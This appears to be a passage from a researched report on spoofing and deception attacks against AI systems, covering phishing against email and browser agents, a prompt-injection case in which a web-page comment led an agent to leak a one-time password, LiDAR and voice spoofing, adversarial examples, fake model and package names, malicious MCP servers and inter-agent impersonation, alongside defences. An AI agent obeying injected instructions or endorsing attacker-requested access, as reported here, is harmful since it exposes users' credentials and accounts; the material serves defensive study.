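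GPT-4o mini let through fewer than 1 percent of the phishing emails under a prompt that stressed security. The same model let through 97 percent under a prompt that described a busy boss and told it not to waste time on "excessive verification". Six of the prompts represented ordinary ways to set up an assistant, and their averages across all 11 models show the downside of caution.

| What the prompt stressed | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
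|---|---|---|
| Security and caution | 7% | 57% |
| Productivity, while separating safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
| That colleagues routinely share documents | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness, without blocking legitimate requests | 40% | 36% |
| Only the task itself | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency for a busy boss | 55% | 26% |

An assistant that blocks more than half of legitimate email is impractical, so Litvak wrote more specific prompts, including one that told the model to check whether the link led to the same domain as the sender's address. With that prompt, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7 percent of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8 percent of the legitimate ones. That error rate still matters in a real inbox, where phishing is rarer than in the test. If 100 of 10,000 emails were phishing, the agent would block about 94 of them along with about 376 legitimate emails.

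The rule's results also depended on Litvak's choice of emails. In 98.4 percent of the legitimate ones, the sender and the link shared a domain, but real colleagues constantly share links to Zoom or Google Docs. GPT-4o mini blocked 72 of another 100 legitimate emails whose links led to a different domain. Attackers can also get around the rule by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the sender and the link. GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell to 30 percent on 73 phishing emails of this kind.

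Litvak then told the models to block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o mini now caught 77 percent of those 73 emails and blocked 8 percent of legitimate emails. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 96 percent but blocked 68 percent of legitimate emails. A company that copies another's prompt or changes its own model therefore needs to test the combination.

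Ten phishing emails got past all three models that Litvak examined more closely. When he tried them again, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each let nine through, and Grok 4.1 Fast let seven through. The models' explanations are more informative than these rates, which are high partly because he chose emails that had already worked. GPT-4o mini, for example, called an attacker-registered domain "established", although it had no way to check. Litvak concludes that agents need outside information, such as a domain's age or a list of known malicious links, but he did not test an agent that had it.

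### What the tests show about real products

None of these experiments attacked a commercial product in normal use.

| Study | Test environment | Models | Did the attack adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Invented emails; the agent chose actions and drafted replies, but nothing was sent | Fifteen, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | To six of the models; the other nine received emails prepared for others or from the shared instructions |
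| Guo and colleagues | Copies of 80 real web pages and fake login pages | Four, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | To each page |
| Litvak | Invented emails with real malicious links; the model only gave a verdict | Eleven, mostly fast and cheap | No, apart from the 73 emails with matching domains |
| Hossen | Simulated consent and settings pages | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in the main tests | No |
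| Wu and colleagues | Rebuilt scam websites | Six, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 | No |

Real products could resist phishing better than these figures suggest. An email service filters out many phishing messages before they reach an agent, and can verify where a message came from. It may also have a record of whether the user has written to the sender before. Litvak gave the models only the sender's address, the subject and the text. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that some newer models are much harder to fool, since the four that did worst appear to be mostly small or older. But companies that process large volumes of email have a reason to choose small, cheap models, which is why Litvak tested them.

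A determined attacker with more time could also do better than the researchers did. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected every email that Tan and colleagues adapted to it but missed a third of those written from the shared instructions, so their adaptation evidently had not found the model's weaknesses.

At least one example comes from a released product. Hossen cites a disclosure about an AI browser whose agent was asked to summarise a public web page. Instructions in a comment on the page led the agent to read a one-time password from the user's mailbox and post it back. This proves that such an attack is possible but does not show how common it is.

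Few studies have compared agents with people under the same conditions. *SusBench* (2025) tested 29 people and five agents on web pages with dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. The people avoided 67.5 percent of them and the agents between 62.4 and 68.3 percent, so the two were about equally susceptible. This result may not carry over to phishing. Litvak contrasts 97 percent, his worst result for any combination of model and prompt, with the 9 to 20 percent of people who fall for simulated phishing in other studies. Because he used a worst case and those people received different emails, the comparison is weak evidence on whether agents are more gullible than people.

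### Defences that fit

A warning is the easiest defence to add. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence telling the agent that some websites might be scams, the share of runs ending in deception fell by 24 percentage points, while completion of tasks on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. Hossen's agents often approved access despite an explicit rule, so a warning is worth having but cannot be the only safeguard.

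Keeping passwords out of an agent's reach protects them even if a phishing message deceives the agent. If a password manager holds the password and fills it in only at the genuine site's address, an agent on a copied page has no password to enter. Guo and colleagues cite research in which malicious scripts or browser extensions read passwords after a manager had filled them in, so a passkey is safer where the site offers one. Agents also have more logins than they need. For example, an agent that only summarises web pages can use a browser that isn't logged in to any accounts.

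When an agent must be logged in, the service can check its requests. Hossen had the service record what the user's task authorised before the agent opened any page. The service then rejected any request to grant access or register an address if the request did not match that record. The agents made the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every one. It accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. For this check to work, the service needs to have a way to tell that an agent is acting and what its task is, which few services are likely to have today. The user must also name the account or address involved, because an instruction such as "complete any pending setup tasks" would authorise nothing.

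Asking the user for approval before the agent logs in, grants access or pays someone new is easier to introduce. The approval prompt must show the details as the service records them, because the agent's account may repeat the attacker's message. After Hossen's service rejected the access request, the agent's final answer still recommended approving it in 49 of 53 runs. A user who followed that advice would have given the attacker access themselves. If prompts were frequent, people would also get used to approving them without reading, so prompts should be limited to actions that are hard to undo.

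None of this protects secrets already in the mailbox. An agent that can read and send messages could find an access token in an old message and include it in a reply, without visiting a fake page. The user can prevent that by letting the agent draft replies but not send them, or by requiring approval for any message to a new recipient.

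## How are the cameras, microphones and other sensors that feed a model deceived?

Attackers can send a sensor a forged signal, show a biometric system a copied face or voice, or slightly alter a real object so that the model misjudges it. People often call all three spoofing, but they need different fixes. When a forged signal or a copied face gets through, the model may be working as intended, and a more accurate model would reach the same wrong conclusion. Altering a real object is evasion, which exploits the model's own errors.

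### Forged signals

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines sensor spoofing as the injection of a deceptive physical signal that the sensor trusts as legitimate. LiDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars, fires pulses in many directions and times their reflections to measure distance. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the reflection from a wall 30 metres away comes back after about 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's stronger pulse reaches the sensor after 67 nanoseconds, the LiDAR records an obstacle 10 metres away. The model that recognises objects then receives what *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls "seemingly legitimate, but actually erroneous, data".

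A satellite-navigation receiver also depends on timing, because it calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with imitations. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) notes that a vehicle under such an attack would leave its intended route even if its steering software made no mistakes.

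Signed positioning signals prevent only some spoofing. Europe's Galileo satellites attach authentication data to their navigation messages, so a suitable receiver can reject forged messages. But an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them a moment later. The signature is still valid, but the delay changes the position the receiver calculates. A car can also compare its satellite position with readings from its wheel and motion sensors, which should expose a sudden jump but may miss a slow drift.

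### LiDAR spoofing at driving speed

Earlier researchers spoofed LiDAR mostly in laboratories or on vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested spoofing on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. Their roadside device located the car's LiDAR from about 110 metres away, tracked it and flooded it with laser pulses, hiding the real reflections from a pedestrian among false ones. At 60 km/h, the object detector missed the pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

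A person drove the car on a private road, and the pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane. The experiment therefore measured what the detector would have missed, not what a self-driving car would have done. The researchers also attacked a vehicle driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system, but at much lower speeds. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when it was not under attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when it was. In another test, at 15 km/h, the attack made the vehicle stop in front of a wall that did not exist and stay there until the attack ended.

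Newer LiDARs are harder to spoof. Many vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the ghost-wall attack because that attack depends on predicting where the LiDAR is scanning. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, such as sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap and ignoring reflections that don't match. Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, so any protection against attackers is a by-product.

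Sato and colleagues developed a variant of their attack to get past fingerprinting. In a test at 60 km/h with one LiDAR that uses fingerprinting, the detector missed the pedestrian every time from more than 40 metres away, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. Without an attack, it detected the pedestrian just 49 percent of the time at that closer range, so the attack may have had no effect there.

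Attackers can also deceive LiDAR without lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes using electromagnetic interference to hide a car, with a success rate above 80 percent, but only within four metres of the sensor and at speeds below 10 km/h. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to make objects appear or disappear to the sensor. Fingerprinting would probably not stop the mirror attack, because the redirected light comes from the LiDAR itself.

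Combining sensors helps if the car's software gives enough weight to the ones that are working. A camera might detect a pedestrian that the LiDAR misses. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, describes how a spoofed LiDAR reading can lead to a missed object, a planning error and a collision. That sequence depends on LiDAR data dominating the combined result. Sato and colleagues consider combining sensors "far from being sufficient" as a defence at present, because highly automated vehicles rely heavily on LiDAR and researchers have also found ways to deceive cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

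*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing a car's scan with those of neighbouring vehicles, since an attacker can usually target only one vehicle at a time. This requires nearby vehicles that share their data and a way to verify that their messages are genuine.

A car can also detect that its LiDAR is being blinded, because flooding produces a distinctive random pattern. Sato and colleagues recommend that cars check for this pattern and respond safely, for instance by slowing down. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the scene hidden by such attacks. A LiDAR normally keeps only the strongest peak in the light it receives from each direction and discards the rest of the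 recording, which may contain the real reflection.

The researchers trained a neural network to find the real reflection among the attacker's false pulses. The attacker's beam spreads wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses reach several receivers at once, while real reflections differ according to what each beam hit. The network relies mainly on this difference. In real-world tests, it recovered 92 percent of the vehicles hidden by the attack when the LiDAR was stationary and 73 percent when it was moving. The method works only if the LiDAR makes its full recording available, so the researchers had to develop a suitable unit with a manufacturer.

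### Copied faces and voices

A face-recognition system compares an image with a stored record. If someone holds up a good photograph of the right person, the system should report a match, because the image does show that person. A liveness check tests whether the person is really in front of the camera. It may measure depth or skin texture, or prompt the user to turn their head.

In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes and presented images or videos of other people to claim unemployment benefits. Later, according to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The count of 80,000 includes only attempts the company noticed, so it does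 not show how many others succeeded.

Vassilev and colleagues classify all these cases as evasion, although they need different fixes. If a matcher accepts a photograph of the right person, the system lacks a liveness check, whereas if it mistakes a man in a wig for somebody else, the matcher itself has made an error and needs correcting.

Testers score presentation-attack detection with two error rates, which ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for such tests, calls APCER and BPCER. APCER is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, and BPCER is the share of genuine users it rejects. Suppose testers try a system at two settings with 100 printed photographs, 100 masks and 1,000 genuine users.

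| Invented test | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs accepted | 2 of 100 (2%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| Masks accepted | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Genuine users rejected | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

At the lenient setting, the system accepts 16 percent of all attacks, but an attacker who knows its weakness will use a mask and succeed 30 percent of the time. Under the standard, testers therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of attack. A bank might choose the strict setting for large transfers, while a phone maker might decide that customers would not tolerate being locked out 12 percent of the time. A vendor that publishes only the rate of accepted attacks or only the rate of rejected users reveals little, because a system can accept no attacks by rejecting everybody.

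A liveness check can also fail if the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a deepfake video straight into the app. The service therefore needs evidence that the images came from a real camera and that they show a live person.

### Cloned voices

Some companies identify callers by comparing their speech with a stored voice sample, a process called speaker verification. It should reject a stranger's own voice but is likely to accept a good clone of the customer's, so the company also needs a detector for synthetic speech. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) is about combining the two. The same clones can deceive a colleague or relative on the phone without any sensor or model having to accept the voice.

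Researchers compare detectors through ASVspoof, a series of public competitions. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports that attacks in real, variable physical spaces were difficult to detect. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test with many more speakers and recording conditions. Contributors generated the attacks and tested them on stand-in detectors. For the first time, the organisers also included adversarial attacks, in which the attacker alters fake speech to mislead the detector, adding evasion to a presentation attack. The attacks significantly compromised the organisers' baseline systems, but the competitors' systems did substantially better.

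*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) describes an evaluation set of 680,774 recordings, of which 542,086 were fake. The recordings came from 737 speakers who did not appear in the training data, and the fakes used 16 attack methods, compared with eight in the training data. The organisers also applied different kinds of audio compression to imitate real transmission and storage. The set tests whether a detector can handle fakes unlike the ones it trained on. Companies need detectors that can do this because they cannot know which cloning tool the next caller will use.

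*XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025), by one of the competing teams, says that existing detectors of spoofed speech generalise poorly and tend to overfit, meaning that they learn peculiarities of their training set. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) says that the competition's use of crowdsourcing makes it harder to be sure where recordings came from and whether their labels are right, and that results are harder to reproduce because the organisers have not fully disclosed the attack methods.

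As in Litvak's email test, attacks are far more common in the evaluation set than they would be on a bank's phone line. Nearly 80 percent of the set's recordings were fake. Suppose a detector misjudges 5 percent of real recordings and 5 percent of fake ones. In the evaluation set, about 99 percent of the recordings it flagged would be fake. At a bank where one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged calls would be fake, and staff might soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

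Asking callers to repeat a random phrase stops an attacker who has only old recordings of the customer, but not one whose software can clone the voice during the call. A bank that also requires a passkey for payments does not have to rely on detecting fake voices.

### Small changes that mislead a model

In an evasion attack the sensor may report the world accurately. The camera really does see a stop sign with stickers on it, and the model classifies it wrongly. Researchers describe the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

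maximise J(θ, x + η, y) over η, subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, y is the correct answer and θ stands for the model's weights. J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker chooses the change η to increase the loss, but may not alter any pixel by more than ε. Training leaves the input unchanged and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

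*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) gives a quick, approximate way to calculate an adversarial change to an image, η = ε sign(∇ₓJ). The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. The attacker shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. One neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

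A simple model shows how such small changes can have a large effect. It takes an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, multiplies each of the 10,000 values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results to get a score. It classifies the image as a stop sign if the score is negative and a speed limit sign if it is positive. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens the rest by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so together they add 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

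If the score was −5, it is now +5. Under the usual formula for converting a score to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the probability of a speed limit rises from 0.7 percent to 99.3 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.1. Larger images can make the attack easier because they have more pixels to change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear model. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are considerably less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the argument's basic assumption. The example shows how tiny changes can add up, but real networks probably have other weaknesses too.

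The attacker needs the weights to calculate the gradient exactly, and car makers do not publish them. Without the weights, he can build an attack on a substitute model and try it on the target, because different models often make similar mistakes. If he can query the target, he can also search for a change that works. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

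### Do altered signs fool real cars?

An attack on a physical object has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial system, and later studies reported high success rates, mostly on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, tested whether those results carry over to cars that people can buy.

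Researchers took three published methods that use stickers to hide a sign from recognition systems and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph signs. They then drove four cars from leading brands in the United States past the signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute model, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. Overall, 6.67 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original studies transferred the attacks between models.

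The attacks probably did not fail because they were poorly reproduced. Wang and colleagues had to recreate the methods because nobody had published the code, but their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the substitute models. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every car sold by the brands they tested, although they tested only one car model from each. They also drove at only 5 mph, on a sunny rooftop car park.

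Much of the difference may come from how the cars store signs in memory. Three of the four kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. If such a car's detector recognises an altered stop sign in half of the camera's frames, researchers who count frames would call the attack 50 percent successful, but the attack fails because the car needs to recognise the sign only once.

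A car's memory of signs it has detected helps an attacker who puts up a fake one, because he needs to fool the detector only briefly. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes posters that a detector takes for a stop sign or a speed limit sign although they lack features that people look for, such as the word "STOP". In outdoor video from a camera set up like the one in a commercial driving system, the fakes fooled a detector in 83.3 percent of frames overall. The fake stop sign worked in only 47.8 percent of frames at night, but a car that remembers signs could still accept it.

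### Training against evasion

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model the correct answer for them. Vassilev and colleagues consider it one of the few approaches that have remained effective, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. It also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to keep generating new attacks as the model changes.

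Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. For some inputs, this mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but it also reduces accuracy. Many other published defences have failed under serious attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 defences. A company should therefore ask whether the people who tested a defence designed their attacks specifically to break it.

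A guarantee against small changes also does not cover a fake poster or a blurred picture. Vassilev and colleagues describe research on a commercial detector that judges from images whether web pages are phishing attempts. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images rather than solving an optimisation problem.

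## How are the names and identities of models, tools and agents faked?

AI software downloads many of its parts, such as models and packages, by name from public registries and runs whatever file comes back. AI agents also act on messages from other programs that supply their own names and permissions. An attacker who takes over a name, or falsely claims one, can therefore get a malicious file installed or a false message obeyed without breaking into anything. This is spoofing, unlike the LiteLLM attacks, in which intruders altered a genuine package. Companies can prevent much of it by checking a file's exact version or a sender's digital signature, but a file or sender that passes these checks may still be unsafe.

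### Model names that change hands

Each model on Hugging Face has a two-part name, made up of the name of the account that published it and a name for the model. Developers write this name into their programs, which download the model when they need it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that after somebody deleted an account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could upload a different model under the old name, and programs that still requested the old model would receive the new one.

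If the owner only deletes the account, those programs stop working, which gives developers a chance to notice. The danger is greater when the owner first transfers the models to another account, for instance after a company takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and developers have no reason to update them. Once an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect stops and the programs receive the attacker's file without interruption.

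Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model. On Google's platform this was a container with limited reach, but on Microsoft's they obtained permissions that could have given an attacker a foothold in a customer's cloud account.

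Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register. They reported no criminal use of the method. Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the wider risk remained.

Developers can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting an exact version of a model as well as its name. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Git gives each saved version an identifier calculated from its contents and history. An attacker can reuse both parts of the name but cannot, in practice, make a different version with the same identifier. A program that requests the pinned version will stop with an error instead of loading the attacker's file. It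 will also stop if the original is no longer available, so Saraf and Balassiano recommend that companies keep their own scanned copies of important models.

Pinning does not help someone who chooses the wrong model. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy that the security company's researchers found on 7 May under the account name "Open-OSS". It reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a program that installed an infostealer on Windows computers. The copy was on Hugging Face's trending list, with more than 200,000 downloads in a day, although HiddenLayer thought the attackers had probably inflated that number. Hugging Face has since disabled access to it, according to The Hacker News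 (2026). Users could have avoided the copy by following a link from OpenAI's own website, but not by relying on the download count.

### Package names that models invent

Attackers have long registered package names that are one typing mistake away from a popular name. Language models are another source of wrong names, because the code they write sometimes requires packages that don't exist. Trying to install a nonexistent package produces a harmless error, but if an attacker has registered the name, the programmer installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

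In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often this could happen. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from any installation commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They then compared every name with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry.

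The models gave 2.23 million package names, and 19.7 percent of them did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2 percent for three commercial models from OpenAI and 21.7 percent for the open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. The true figures may be higher, because any invented name that somebody had already registered would have counted as real.

An attacker needs to know which names a model will invent again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43 percent of the prompts and never for 39 percent. An attacker could find the names that recur most often by asking a model common programming questions several times, with no special access. Choosing the most probable word at every step, a common way to make a model's answers more predictable, would probably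 not remove these names, because the model consistently gives them a high probability.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names were made up, and roughly one answer in 30 to 45 contained at least one made-up name. DeepSeek's model, the only one with public weights, did about as well as the others, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least for this model.

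The two studies are not perfectly comparable because Churilov collected names from installation commands and from the lines of code that load a package, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly relied on asking the model. Taking names from code can cause errors, since the name used to load a package often differs from the name needed to install it. Earlier versions of Churilov's study contained this error, and correcting it, together with some smaller ones, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

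Smaller models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, at least two of which have fewer than two billion parameters, invented an average of 24.7 percent of package names in Python. Retrieval-augmented generation reduced this to 11.5 percent.

Churilov found 104 names that all five models he tested had invented, so a single malicious package could in principle reach users of several companies' products. Attackers cannot register some of these names because the registries reserve or prohibit them. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented. Only one of the 25 is known to have contained malware, but he did not inspect most of the others, and defenders sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using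 them.

Churilov unintentionally left his list of shared names public for those six months, which provided some evidence about whether attackers watch for such lists. About 1 percent of the names on it were registered, the same share as among the names he never published. The comparison was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only an increase to about 10 percent. Still, for now, models invent usable names far more often than attackers register them. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously belonged to malware. npm now holds 13 of these itself, which should stop attackers from taking them again.

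Checking that a package exists is not an adequate defence. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a programmer's own computer and found that half of the suspicious names were already registered on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil". Python programmers load a popular image library under that name but have to install it as "Pillow". A lookalike is not necessarily malicious, but whoever controls it could make it malicious.

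A company can avoid the problem by letting programmers install only packages from an approved list, but someone then has to review each new request. An approved list matters more when an AI agent installs packages by itself, because no programmer sees the name first.

### Tool servers that impersonate a company

AI assistants use many outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to other software. Programs called MCP servers provide these tools. For example, a developer who wants an assistant to send emails installs a server for an email service and gives it a key to the company's account. The assistant can then use the server hundreds of times without the developer looking at it again.

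In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a service that sends emails for businesses, had published its MCP server's code on GitHub. A developer with no connection to the company uploaded a copy to npm as "postmark-mcp" and later added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that the package was malicious from version 1.0.16. Postmark said it had never published its server on npm, so there was no official package there to compare with the fake.

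The assistant could not have detected the theft because the server added the extra recipient after the assistant had written the request to send the email. A user who checked every draft would not have seen the address either, but it would have appeared in the company's outgoing mail logs.

According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. These dates do not support Koi's account of this case, in which users came to trust the tool over 15 good versions before it became malicious. Koi also warned that such tools can be legitimate for months. It estimated that about 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 weekly downloads and a guess that a fifth of them were in use. The package had only 1,643 downloads in total, and the number of victims is unknown and could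 be much smaller than 300.

Pinning a version would have protected few users because the good versions lasted only two days. The safest precaution was to install the server from a link in Postmark's own documentation. A tool's permissions also matter, because a server that can send email but not read the mailbox exposes only new messages.

Other attackers have imitated tools for programmers. The official MCP server for GitHub was on npm under a name beginning with "@modelcontextprotocol/", a prefix that only its owner can use. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) recorded a malicious package named "mcp-server-github", without the prefix. As soon as someone installed it, it sent details of their computer to the attacker. Programmers can check for the right prefix if they know it.

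Public directories of MCP servers give developers little help in spotting fakes. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that registries lack ways to vet the servers they list. UpGuard, a company that sells security monitoring, counted between 3 and 15 lookalikes per brand on MCP.so, an unmoderated directory with more than 16,500 servers. Stars and copies of a project on GitHub are weak evidence of quality, because an attacker can create or buy them.

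A fake server can also do harm through its tool descriptions. The assistant's software passes these to the model without checking them, and the model uses them to decide what to do. A description can include instructions to collect private files or to change how the model uses a legitimate tool installed alongside it. A company should therefore review the descriptions as well as the code, and repeat the review after each update.

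### Agents that misstate who they are

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which send each other requests and results. In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list of ten risks for AI agents. One is insecure inter-agent communication, which Palo Alto Networks summarises as a lack of encryption, authentication or checks on meaning in the messages agents exchange. According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI07 Explained*, the usual mistake is to trust a message because it came from another agent.

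Suppose the shop with the AI support assistant now uses two agents. A warehouse agent reports returned goods, and a refund agent pays the customers. If the refund agent accepts any message in the right format, an attacker who can reach it can trigger a refund just by sending "kettle returned" with an order number. The shop can prevent this by having the warehouse agent sign its messages with a key that nobody else holds.

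The attacker might instead record a genuine signed message about one kettle and resend it ten times. This is called a replay attack, and the signature is valid each time. If the warehouse agent includes a unique number in each message, the refund agent can reject the copies.

The warehouse agent may also claim authority that it does not have. For example, a customer's note inside a returned parcel might lead it to report that the manager has approved a £500 payment. The message is signed, unaltered and new, and it comes from the warehouse agent, so the refund agent has to check the shop's own records to find out whether the manager approved the payment. OWASP has a separate category, identity and privilege abuse, for agents that misuse credentials or permissions they inherited.

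Agents that work for different companies also need a way to find each other. Some systems use agent cards, short files that give an agent's name, abilities and address. An attacker who registers a false card under a trusted company's name could receive tasks meant for that company, along with their data. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* recommends signed cards and a registry that verifies who is registering.

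It is hard to tell how often attackers do any of this. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident for six of them, but not for insecure communication. PointGuard AI, which sells a product to prevent these attacks, says that attackers can reproduce them cheaply on many vendors' products. The risk probably depends on how many outsiders can send messages to a company's agents, and for most companies that number is still small.

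### Crawlers and agents that use another company's name

AI companies send automated programs to websites, either to collect pages for training and search or to carry out a user's task. Each program identifies itself with a line of text in its requests, called the user-agent string, but anyone can put any name there. A website that uses this string to admit OpenAI's crawler and block unknown ones will also admit a stranger's program that uses the crawler's name. The stranger can then copy the site's content, and OpenAI may get the blame for the traffic.

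Careful websites compare a request's IP address with a list that the AI company publishes, or look up which domain the address belongs to. Somebody has to keep these lists current, and they work less well for agents on rented servers, whose addresses may pass from one customer to another.

Web Bot Auth replaces the claimed name with a signature. The operator of a crawler or agent publishes a public key at a standard address on its own website. The program signs each request with the matching private key and includes the public key's location, so the website receiving the request can verify the signature. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) requires each signature to cover the receiving website's address, the time of signing and an expiry time, so a signature copied from one website does not work on another and soon expires. It only recommends including a single-use number, so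 some websites may be unable to detect a copied request that is sent to them again before the signature expires.

TinyFish points out that the operator can leave the contents of the message, such as a completed form, unsigned. A website that relies on the signature for an order or a payment should therefore check which parts of the request are signed.

Companies began using the system well before it became a standard. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, started accepting signatures in July 2025. According to Crawlbase, on the same day it began blocking AI crawlers by default and started testing a service that lets websites charge them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group that October. According to *web-bot-auth*, the group planned to submit finished specifications by the end of April 2026.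 It adopted its first draft only in September. Meunier and Major, engineers at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

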